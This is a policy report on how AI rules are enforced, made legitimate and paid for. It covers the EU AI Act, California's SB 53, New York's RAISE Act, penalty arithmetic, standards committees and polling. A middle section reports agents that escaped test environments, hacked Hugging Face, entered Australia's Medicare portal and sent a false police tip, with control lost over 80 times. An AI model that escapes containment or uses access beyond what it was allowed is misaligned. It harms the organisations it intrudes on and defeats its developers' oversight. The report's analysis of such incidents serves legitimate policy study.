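|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | June 2024 | August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2025 | No main duty |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | June 2024 | August 2, 2026 and August 2, 2027 | Not yet; now December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 | Main duties postponed |
| California, SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | Annual audits, before the final vote |
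| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025; rewritten in early 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Not yet | Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 2026 | Audits from 2028 | Audits not yet | No main duty since signature |
| Colorado, 2024 act | May 2024 | February 1, 2026, later June 30, 2026 | Never | Many safety and testing duties |

Of these laws, only Colorado's was replaced outright, and the state still has a law on the subject. The laws' requirements have fared less well. California and New York each dropped a demanding duty before the final text, Colorado dropped several, and the EU's high-risk duties do not yet bind anyone.

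All these losses and delays came before the duties applied. The two sets of frontier duties already in force have kept their main content, for 16 months in Europe and 11 in California. This fits the idea that companies stop fighting a rule once they have paid to comply with it, but the period is short, and large developers could meet most of these duties without giving up a model release.

The length of the wait before a law applies may also matter, because a long wait gives opponents more time to organise. SB 53 applied about three months after Newsom signed it, and the EU's general-purpose duties applied a year after the Act entered into force. The planned wait was more than 20 months for Colorado's act and two years for the EU's first high-risk duties. But the laws with long waits also covered many more companies, and six cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

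Statutory disclosure duties that were already in force have lasted, but several duties that would have cost developers more never took effect. The record therefore only partly supports the claim that statutes last longest. The Illinois audits will be a better test because opponents have until 2028 to persuade the state to postpone them or the federal government to override them.

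## What happens when a rule is broken

Enforcing a rule takes four steps. Someone has to notice the breach (detection), collect evidence of it (proof), decide that the conduct broke the rule (decision) and penalize the rule-breaker (sanction). A case that fails at any step usually ends there.

### Who can carry out each step

| Arrangement | Detection | Proof | Decision | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
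| Company safety policy | Company staff | Company records | The company | Whatever the company imposes on itself |
| Joint pledge | Journalists, researchers, other signatories | Mostly public documents | Nobody | Embarrassment |
| Testing institute | Tests of models that developers provide | Its own results | Technical findings only | None |
| Independent auditor | Records and staff the auditor may see | Audit report | An opinion on compliance | Refusing a certificate |
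| Statute | Incident reports, whistleblowers, victims, the press | Subpoenas and other legal demands | Regulator or court | Fines and orders |

Only a statute covers all four steps, but it still relies on others to detect violations. California's SB 53 depends heavily on developers reporting their own incidents to the state's emergency services office. Those reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to CalMatters, so outsiders cannot check whether a developer filed one. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary without names, according to ZwillGen.

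Employees can also reveal violations, and SB 53 bars developers from silencing staff who reasonably believe that the company is breaking the act or endangering the public. Contractors may see the same problems, but legislators removed them from this protection before the bill passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

A missing document is the easiest breach to detect, because anyone can look for it on the company's website. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI might have broken California's SB 53 by releasing its latest models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control over a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Only the state's attorney general can take a company to court for such an omission.

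Testing institutes could help regulators prove a breach, because they have the staff to interpret a model's behaviour. The June text of the bill to give the American institute a basis in law would limit this help by barring governments from using a developer's information to regulate the activity concerned. Illinois will add auditors from 2028, who may find breaches that a developer has missed or does not want to report.

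### Powers and maximum penalties

The European Commission has the strongest powers over general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission can evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers. Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of a developer's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to developers with a turnover below €500 million.

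The Commission can impose this fine on a developer that, intentionally or through negligence:

- breaks one of its duties under the Act;
- withholds information that the Commission has demanded, or gives misleading answers;
- refuses to let the Commission evaluate a model;
- ignores a demand to reduce a risk or withdraw a model.

The Commission can therefore punish a developer for hiding a problem without first proving what went wrong inside the company. It must hear the developer before fining it, and the fine must fit the seriousness and length of the breach. The developer can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

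California's maximum penalty is much lower. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies when a large developer fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. The attorney general has to sue for it, and a court decides. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators had earlier reduced the maximum from $10 million.

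New York's RAISE Act will let the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 set these limits at $10 million and $30 million.

### How a voluntary promise gains legal force

Some laws require companies to keep their own promises. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks and review them at least once a year (Mayer Brown, 2025). Suppose a developer's framework says that outside experts will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. If the developer skips the test, the attorney general only has to prove that the framework contained the promise and that the developer broke it, not that the model was dangerous or the test was necessary.

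How useful this power is depends on how a developer words its promises. A developer that promises to use outside experts "where appropriate" can skip them and argue that using them was not appropriate. SB 53 prevents a developer from quietly breaking a promise, but the developer can still withdraw the promise openly by publishing a weaker framework before it changes its practice.

Consumer-protection law covers statements outside the framework, such as a blog post or an advertisement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A company that falsely says it tests every model may have deceived its customers, even though these laws don't require it to test its models.

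Claims about current practice are easier to enforce than promises about the future. The claim "We monitor every experiment" is false if half the experiments run without monitoring. The promise "We will invest more in monitoring" is deceptive mainly if the company never meant to keep it, and intentions are hard to prove. A company can also avoid deceiving anyone from then on by announcing that it is dropping a promise.

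The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It normally obtains an order that requires the company to change its conduct, and it can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook agreed to such an order, which took effect in 2012, after the FTC accused it of misleading users about their privacy. Seven years later, in 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. A promise that began as voluntary eventually led to a payment of about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, which was three times as large, relative to revenue, as the maximum fine under Article 101.

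These laws also create more legal risk for a developer that publishes detailed safety claims than for one that publishes almost nothing, because prosecutors have more statements to check. SB 53 reduces the advantage of publishing little by requiring large developers to publish a framework. It also protects some false statements if the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

### What a possible fine costs

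A hypothetical company with $20 billion in yearly turnover would face a maximum European fine of 3% of turnover, or $600 million, for breaking a rule. If it was deciding whether to break the rule and thought it had a 50% chance of having to pay that fine, its expected cost would be $300 million.

| Penalty | Maximum | Expected cost at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | $600 million | $300 million |
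| California, SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $500,000 |
| New York, RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $500,000 |
| New York, RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $1.5 million |

The company earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. If breaking the rule let it release a model a month early and make an extra $200 million, California's penalty for one violation would not deter it, even if it were certain to pay. The European fine would deter it if the chance of paying the maximum were above one third.

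A 50% chance is also quite high for a case with four steps, because each step would have to succeed about 84% of the time once the earlier ones had succeeded (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5). If each step succeeded half the time, the company would pay in one case out of 16, and the expected European fine would fall to $37.5 million. A regulator could therefore deter more breaches by improving detection than by raising the maximum fine.

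State penalties can grow with the number of violations. A developer that failed to report 50 incidents could face up to $50 million under SB 53. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are up to $2,500 per violation, but they can total far more. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 for each of a large number of misleading communications, under this law and a related one on advertising.

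These sums are too high if the authority asks for less than the maximum or takes years to win. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year would value an expected $300 million fine three years from now at about $225 million today.

These figures are too low if the company faces other consequences. An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, could close a profitable line of work. If the Commission made the hypothetical company withdraw a model that earned $2 billion a year in Europe, three months off the market would cost $500 million in sales, almost as much as the maximum fine. Customers might also leave, and people or businesses harmed by the breach might sue for damages. These other costs could easily matter more than a state penalty of $1 million.

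### Agents that entered other organisations' systems

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task with little human direction, for example by visiting websites and running programs. In 2026, several developers found that their agents had entered outside computer systems without permission. These incidents tested how well the four steps worked.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents were escaping the test environment. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues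 OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

A breach in Australia took longer to detect. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. OpenAI said it discovered this in August and found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

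Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI notified the Australian government of the Medicare breach in September by writing to a low-level public email inbox. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman a week before that formal notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show further delays by the government after the notice arrived.

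Companies found more cases when they searched their records. OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also said their systems had hacked into places they should not have.

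A victim discovered the attack on Hugging Face, and the developer discovered the one on Medicare. Government testing before release would probably have missed both. Australia's AI Safety Institute joined the official review only after OpenAI had notified the government.

### What the companies did

OpenAI paused some work, published technical and independent reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee in October.

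OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The act counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI could argue that this part of the definition did not require it to report the attack on Hugging Face.

### What the authorities did

The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026)). By mid-October it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. The agency wanted records of the incidents, marketing materials and information about privacy policies, which suggests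 it may be comparing what the companies told customers with what they did.

Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to the White House's AI task force. The task force is more concerned with keeping American companies in the lead than with regulating them. His membership gives the administration another opportunity to influence the person in charge of the case, though it does not prove that he will drop it.

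The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October about their security, outside testing and monitoring of models. On November 6 it asked how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said both companies had reported incidents, but the reports did not give her office a full picture. She admitted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

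The Commission may also face a dispute at the decision step, because some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market, and many of the incidents happened during tests. A Commission official answered that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If a court rejected the official's reading, good evidence about an escaped test model would not be enough for a fine.

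California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went furthest. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. In the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he said that developers whose models carry out cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable". He sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it had misled the public by calling its tests closely controlled and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance (a harm to a whole community).

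The title of Bonta's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute but not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53's penalty section provides only for payments, whereas Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's testing and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court found 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000, but it could be much higher if the court counted every misleading statement to a customer as a separate violation.

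OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta alleges the company otherwise answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company had engaged constructively with the state and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer had found. No court has yet assessed either account.

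OpenAI holds most of the records of what its agents did, so California needs OpenAI's cooperation to prove much of its case. NPR points out that the state also drew on OpenAI's voluntary disclosures. Other developers may conclude they should disclose less unless the law requires or rewards disclosure.

On November 12, four advocacy groups also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want a court to stop the companies from developing new models. Private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties under this law. They must also show that they lost money or property because of the conduct they are suing over, so the groups may have trouble getting a court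 to decide whether the companies acted unfairly.

### Australia's search for a law to apply

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). By November, the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Head Topics reports that the agent had broken no current law and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. The lack of a police report does not by itself show that OpenAI's conduct was legal, but the government chose to change the law instead of testing whether the existing law applied.

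On November 10, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the review without publishing its findings. The review advised the government to "consider" compulsory reporting with deadlines, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), but Albanese said the new rules would require reporting. The government will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent serious misconduct by its AI systems. It plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027.

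Companies that report an incident on time would probably receive some protection from penalties. This could improve detection, because a developer that expects a fine for every report has a reason to stay silent. The protection would need limits, since a developer could otherwise escape a penalty for serious negligence by admitting it promptly. OpenAI and Anthropic told Parliament in October that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone and would welcome a reporting law.

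### Is an unenforced law any better than a pledge?

By mid-November 2026, none of the official proceedings over these incidents had produced a fine or a court order. OpenAI had suffered bad publicity, legal costs and lost working time, all of which could also have followed from breaking a joint pledge. SB 53 had been in force since January, but it did not lead OpenAI to notice the intrusions sooner. These facts support the claim that an unenforced law is no better than a pledge.

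But the authorities had got further than the organiser of a pledge could have. California's subpoenas were legally binding, and OpenAI admitted more incidents to the attorney general's office than it had disclosed publicly. The Commission can fine a developer that gives misleading answers to its questions, a power the White House lacks over the signatories of its accord.

A law can also influence companies that have never paid a fine. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington observed that most American companies obeyed pollution rules most of the time, even though inspections were infrequent and fines were rare and small. He showed that a regulator could achieve this by inspecting past offenders much more closely, because companies would then obey partly to avoid the extra inspections. An AI regulator could do the same only if it could inspect developers, and California's SB 53 does not provide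 for routine inspections.

It is also too early to call the European rules unenforced. The Commission gained its power to fine AI developers on August 2, 2026, after the agents had entered the Medicare portal and Hugging Face. Under its law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. Three months without an AI fine is therefore ordinary, though slow compared with the release of new models.

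California's lawsuit is a stronger argument for enforceable law than for a special law on frontier AI. Bonta could have brought most of the deception case without SB 53, under the decades-old Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 adds duties to publish and report, which give a prosecutor more to base a case on. Without those duties, a developer could avoid most deception claims by making no promises.

A law loses its advantage over a pledge once developers have good reason to expect authorities to ignore proven breaches. In Europe, they would have such a reason if the Commission could prove that OpenAI or Anthropic had given it misleading answers about the incidents, but did not fine the company.

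## Who has the right to set the rules

Legitimacy is the right to set a rule, as distinct from the power to enforce it. The European Commission can fine OpenAI because elected governments and an elected parliament gave it that power. OpenAI decides in its own safety framework how much danger the public should accept from its models, but no voter gave it the right to.

Philosophers usually ask whether a rule-maker has the right to set rules, while social scientists ask whether people believe it does. People may believe this of a ruler who has no good claim to rule. The argument that legitimacy makes rules last is about belief, because a rule-maker's right gives people a reason to defend its rules only if they recognise that right.

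### Three sources of legitimacy

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from consent and representation, as when people elect those who make their rules, while output legitimacy comes from good results. In 2013 the political scientist Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from a fair and open procedure. Rule-makers have it if they work in public, listen to the people affected and answer for their decisions.

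Good results can partly make up for weak representation. Many voters, for example, accept the decisions of unelected central bankers while prices stay stable. Schmidt argues that a fair procedure, by contrast, cannot make up for a rule that fails, although secrecy or corruption can discredit a rule that would otherwise have worked.

| Rule-maker | Input | Throughput | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | The public has no vote | The company can change its policy without consulting outsiders | Knows its models best, but judges its own success |
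| Testing institute | An elected government controls it | Ministers can decide what it publishes | Finds weaknesses, but cannot make developers fix them |
| Standards body | National members vote, but many experts work for companies | The public can comment on drafts, but not attend meetings | Writes detailed rules, often late |
| Legislature | Voters can remove its members | Debates and votes are public, but much of the bargaining is not | Writes binding rules, with a higher risk of technical mistakes |

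As the legal scholar Julia Black described in 2008, a body without state authority also has to win over several audiences because it cannot order anyone to accept it, and what satisfies one audience may alienate another. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, for instance, would need developers to hand over their models and the public to trust its verdicts. Publishing every failed test would help win the public's trust, but developers might then stop cooperating. INPO could keep nuclear plants' grades secret because a federal regulator also oversaw the plants.

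### Accurate experts and mistaken legislators

Suppose a panel of scientists always predicts correctly how much harm a model will do. Nobody elected the scientists, and nobody can dismiss them or overturn their decisions. They predict that releasing a certain model will lead to 200 deaths a year through misuse and save 2,000 lives through better medicine, mostly in other countries. They can't decide whether to allow the release from these predictions alone, because the decision also depends on how to weigh some people's deaths against other people's lives, and they have no more right to settle that than anyone else.

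The panel should therefore answer the factual questions and leave the acceptable level of risk to people the public can remove. Outsiders also need some way to check the panel's work, so they can tell if it stops being accurate.

Elected legislators can have the right to make a rule and still write one that does not work. Keith reports an example from Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA, who said that some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. Because the legislators are elected, voters can press them to correct such a law.

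The chance that mistakes get corrected can matter as much as accuracy. Suppose experts and legislators each write ten rules a year. The experts get one in 20 wrong and never correct a mistake, so five bad rules are in force after ten years. The legislators get one in five wrong but correct each mistake after two years, so only about four bad rules are in force at any time. If corrections take three years, that number rises to six and the experts do better. The experts would also do better if they corrected their own mistakes. For frontier AI, a single mistake that lets someone build a biological weapon could matter more than all the others together, and correcting it two years later would then be little use.

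### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The European committee JTC 21 is a useful example, although its standards are for high-risk systems such as hiring software, not frontier models. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to identify the committee's members in *Bias baked in* (2025). It found 143 people, mostly through LinkedIn. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 worked for universities or think tanks and 13 for civil society.

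The list relies on what people say about themselves online, and it is incomplete, since the Commission put the total at more than 200 experts. But in January 2025 the Commission agreed that industry was still in the majority.

In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Only people with access to the standards bodies' online platform can see the results. This count may differ from Corporate Europe Observatory's partly because some consultants call themselves independent. If the 24 consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list were not counted as industry, industry's share would fall from 55% to 38%.

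Head counts are also a poor measure of influence. National delegations cast the votes, and a multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. An official on one national committee told the organization that about 20 people on the committee followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

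The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests in standard-setting. They can't vote, but they have some influence over the drafts. The small-business organisation chairs the working group on risk and quality management, and the trade union confederation ETUC leads a group on inclusiveness. ETUC's EU grant averages €366,000 a year and covers all its standards work, including AI.

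Anyone in a member country can comment on a draft during the public enquiry without joining a standards body (ETUC, 2025). But the committee's code of conduct restricts members from revealing who else took part, and the Commission told the European Ombudsman that it holds no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The Commission therefore has no official record of whose employees wrote a standard when it decides whether to give that standard legal effect. On November 27, 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

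A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management, shows why the membership of standards committees matters. Some participants wanted Europe to adopt it for quality management under the AI Act. The Commission refused on the basis of the Act's text, which covers risks to people's health, safety and rights, while the standard defines risk as a danger to the organisation. An expert who sat on both the international and the European committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody had challenged the international definition until Europe needed it for a law. Consumer groups or trade unions might have objected sooner if more of them had been on the committees.

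The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Shaw argue that the Commission should itself take charge of standards that cause serious political disagreement, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The AI Act allows this through "common specifications", which the Commission can issue in place of a private standard. In February 2026, the Commission said it had no plans to use this power at that stage.

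### Why leave rules to experts and industry?

Companies know things about their models that outsiders would take years to learn. The Commission made this argument when the Ombudsman asked whether standards committees should follow the same conflict-of-interest rules as the Commission's own advisory groups. Those rules would exclude anyone working for a company that makes AI systems, and the committees would lose much of their technical expertise. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC objects to private bodies making decisions about fundamental rights, but she also sees an advantage in letting them work out technical details, because a law containing all those details would be even more complex.

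The argument that companies should set the rules because they know the technology best is stronger for frontier models than for hiring software, because so few organisations have trained a frontier model. It justifies giving companies a large part in designing the tests, but not letting them decide what result is good enough, since they profit from releasing the model.

Private rule-makers can also be fast. A company can amend its safety policy in weeks because so few people have to agree, whereas JTC 21 missed its first deadline by more than a year. Bringing more consumer groups, unions and small firms into a standards body would make it more representative but probably slower.

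The best argument for private standards may be their reach. People all over the world use the models that California's legislators regulate, but only Californians elect those legislators. Kenya's standards body, by contrast, can take part in ISO's work. Countries can also adopt a standard without negotiating a treaty. At the end of 2023, 35% of the standards of the European body CEN were direct adoptions from ISO, and 81% of those of its sister body CENELEC came from the IEC. But many of the countries that use a standard had little part in writing it.

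### Whom Americans trust

American polls show little trust in AI companies. In November 2025, Demand Progress, an advocacy group that opposes preemption of state AI laws, commissioned an online survey that asked 2,257 likely voters whether they trusted or distrusted the companies developing AI "to adequately prioritize safety". Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) lists the results as 12%, 70% and 19%. Read in the order of the question, these mean that 12% trusted the companies and 70% distrusted them. Among Republicans, 58% distrusted them.

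Distrust of companies does not mean that people trust the government. In October 2026, the progressive polling group Navigator asked Americans to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. According to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gives no sample size in its summary, they answered:

- independent experts outside government and the AI industry: 48%;
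- a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration: 33%;
- AI companies: 21%;
- an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations: 21%;
- none of those listed: 17%.

Independent experts are the most popular choice even though nobody elects them, so people may care more about rule-makers' knowledge and independence than about voting for them. But "independent experts" is also an attractive label without details, and support might fall once people learned who would choose and pay the experts.

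There is much more agreement that someone should regulate AI. Navigator found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less, with majorities in both parties in favour of more. Rasmussen Reports, a polling company that conservatives often cite, found in September that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation (*Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*). The similar results are reassuring because the two pollsters have such different audiences.

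### What the November elections showed

An exit poll in November 2026 found that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. The figure probably comes from a survey by the firm SSRS for several news organisations. That survey sampled tens of thousands of voters and had a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026).

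By contrast, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI was the main reason for only 1% of votes, the lowest of all the options, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). The results can both be right, because a voter can call several issues "major" but name only one as the most important. Buchanan's respondents also put AI companies and data centers among the industries that Democrats should crack down on.

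The wording of the 56% question is a bigger problem, because it combines AI with data centers. A voter who worries about electricity bills or noise may have no opinion on frontier models. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed a data center in their own community. Gardner's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that opponents of development also won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but that these measures differed widely and 21 of them were in Ohio.

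Lau and colleagues conclude that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. Their results support some action on AI, but they are much less helpful on whether a company, an institute or an agency should decide when a frontier model is safe enough to release.

### Does legitimacy make rules last?

Three premises support the argument that a rule lasts longer if people think its makers had the right to set it. The first is that people accept such a rule more readily. The second is that those who accept a rule will obey and defend it. The third is that their defence makes the rule too hard for opponents to remove or weaken.

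The psychologist Tom Tyler found good evidence for part of this in Chicago. He interviewed 1,575 residents in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later, and described the results in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). People who thought the police and courts used fair procedures were more likely to see them as legitimate, and those who did reported obeying the law more often, whatever they thought of their chances of getting caught. But Tyler studied everyday offences such as speeding. An AI developer has lawyers, investors and rivals, and may be guided more by self-interest than a driver is. Most people also have no direct experience of how a standards committee or a testing institute treats anyone.

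Obeying a rule is also easier than defending it. Navigator found that 21% of Americans ranked AI among their top five priorities in October 2026, up from 7% in December 2025, but 61% named inflation. Someone who wants more regulation may never hear that a legislature has dropped an audit requirement.

The premise about defence has the most evidence against it. In most years from 2010 to 2016, more Americans disliked the Affordable Care Act than liked it, yet the law survived. Its opponents could not get a repeal past President Obama's veto, and in 2017 they fell just short in the Senate. Later that year, Congress removed the penalty for going without insurance, perhaps partly because it was one of the law's least popular parts.

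Popular rules can also lose important provisions. In December 2025, 60% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, but this general support did not keep the release ban in New York's RAISE Act.

Freitas-Groff's study of referendums is another problem for the argument, because most of the policies he followed lasted a century even though barely half the voters had supported them. Each policy began legitimately, with a vote, but broad acceptance cannot explain why they lasted. Lasting may also cause acceptance, since people tend to accept rules they have lived with for years.

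Statutes seem to last longer than company promises, probably more because they are harder to repeal than because elected legislators give them legitimacy. Executive orders help separate the two explanations, because elected presidents issue them but their successors can easily revoke them. Biden's order on AI did not survive the change of president.

Public acceptance still seems to help rules survive an open attack when voters are watching the issue. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that political groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Trahan also turned to floor preemption soon after the vote, though the election may not have been her only reason. A proposal to repeal California's SB 53 would now face similar scrutiny, but few voters would notice if a standards committee adopted a weaker definition of risk.

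## Effects on competition, cost and entry

A technical standard for AI can change developers' costs and the number of rivals they face, so developers will read it, though most voters never will. Rules affect the market in four main ways: they impose fixed costs that small firms find harder to bear, and they can shut out rivals, let careful firms prove that they are careful, and spread from one jurisdiction to others.

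### Fixed costs and thresholds

Writing a safety framework and setting up an incident-reporting system may cost a small developer almost as much as a large one. If these tasks cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual sales and 20% for one with $50 million.

Legislators can change this result with thresholds. The table shows the same $10 million as a share of revenue under different rules.

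| Company | Rule for everyone | Only revenue above $500 million | Only models above a compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion revenue, trains frontier models | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| $50 million revenue, trains frontier models | 20% | Exempt | 20% |
| $50 million revenue, builds on other companies' models | 20% | Exempt | Exempt |

California's SB 53 combines the two thresholds, so its heaviest duties fall only on the company in the first row.

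A revenue threshold makes a company's costs jump when it crosses the threshold. A company with a 20% profit margin earns $100 million on revenue of $500 million. Just above the threshold, it has to pay the $10 million, so it needs revenue of $550 million to earn as much as before. Some companies may therefore prefer to stay small. Economists have found unusually many French firms with just under 50 employees, the size at which many labour rules start to apply. Frontier developers are less likely to hold back their growth, since one that doubles its revenue every year would get from $500 million to $550 million in about seven weeks.

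A compute threshold protects small firms only while computation is expensive. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the American threshold, costs about $139 million. A developer that can afford that can probably also afford $10 million to comply. Training at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cost only about $14 million. If the price of computation halved every two years, training at the American threshold would cost about $17 million after six years. The law would then start to cover much smaller developers unless someone raised the threshold.

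### What compliance costs in practice

The best-known official estimates for the EU AI Act concern high-risk systems, such as hiring software. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. Together these costs equal about 5% to 9% of the system's value. A study for the Commission estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. Companies that already had a quality management system would avoid most of this cost, which again favours established firms. The estimates predate the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, so they can't be used to estimate costs for frontier developers.

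American figures have the same limitation. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites a projected cost of more than $500 million for a California privacy rule on algorithms. That rule affects companies in finance, healthcare, employment and education, whereas SB 53 applies to a handful of developers. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, an article on the New York State Senate's website, complains that opponents of state laws don't estimate the costs, which it calls trivial for trillion-dollar companies. They probably are trivial for those companies, but the same costs may still keep a startup out of the market.

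One reported contract gives an idea of what much closer oversight could cost. According to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, four times the revenue of the small developer in the example. Anthropic agreed to this voluntarily, and a smaller developer could buy a smaller evaluation, but a law requiring every developer to match Anthropic's contract would leave very few companies in the market.

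### How a rule can shut out rivals

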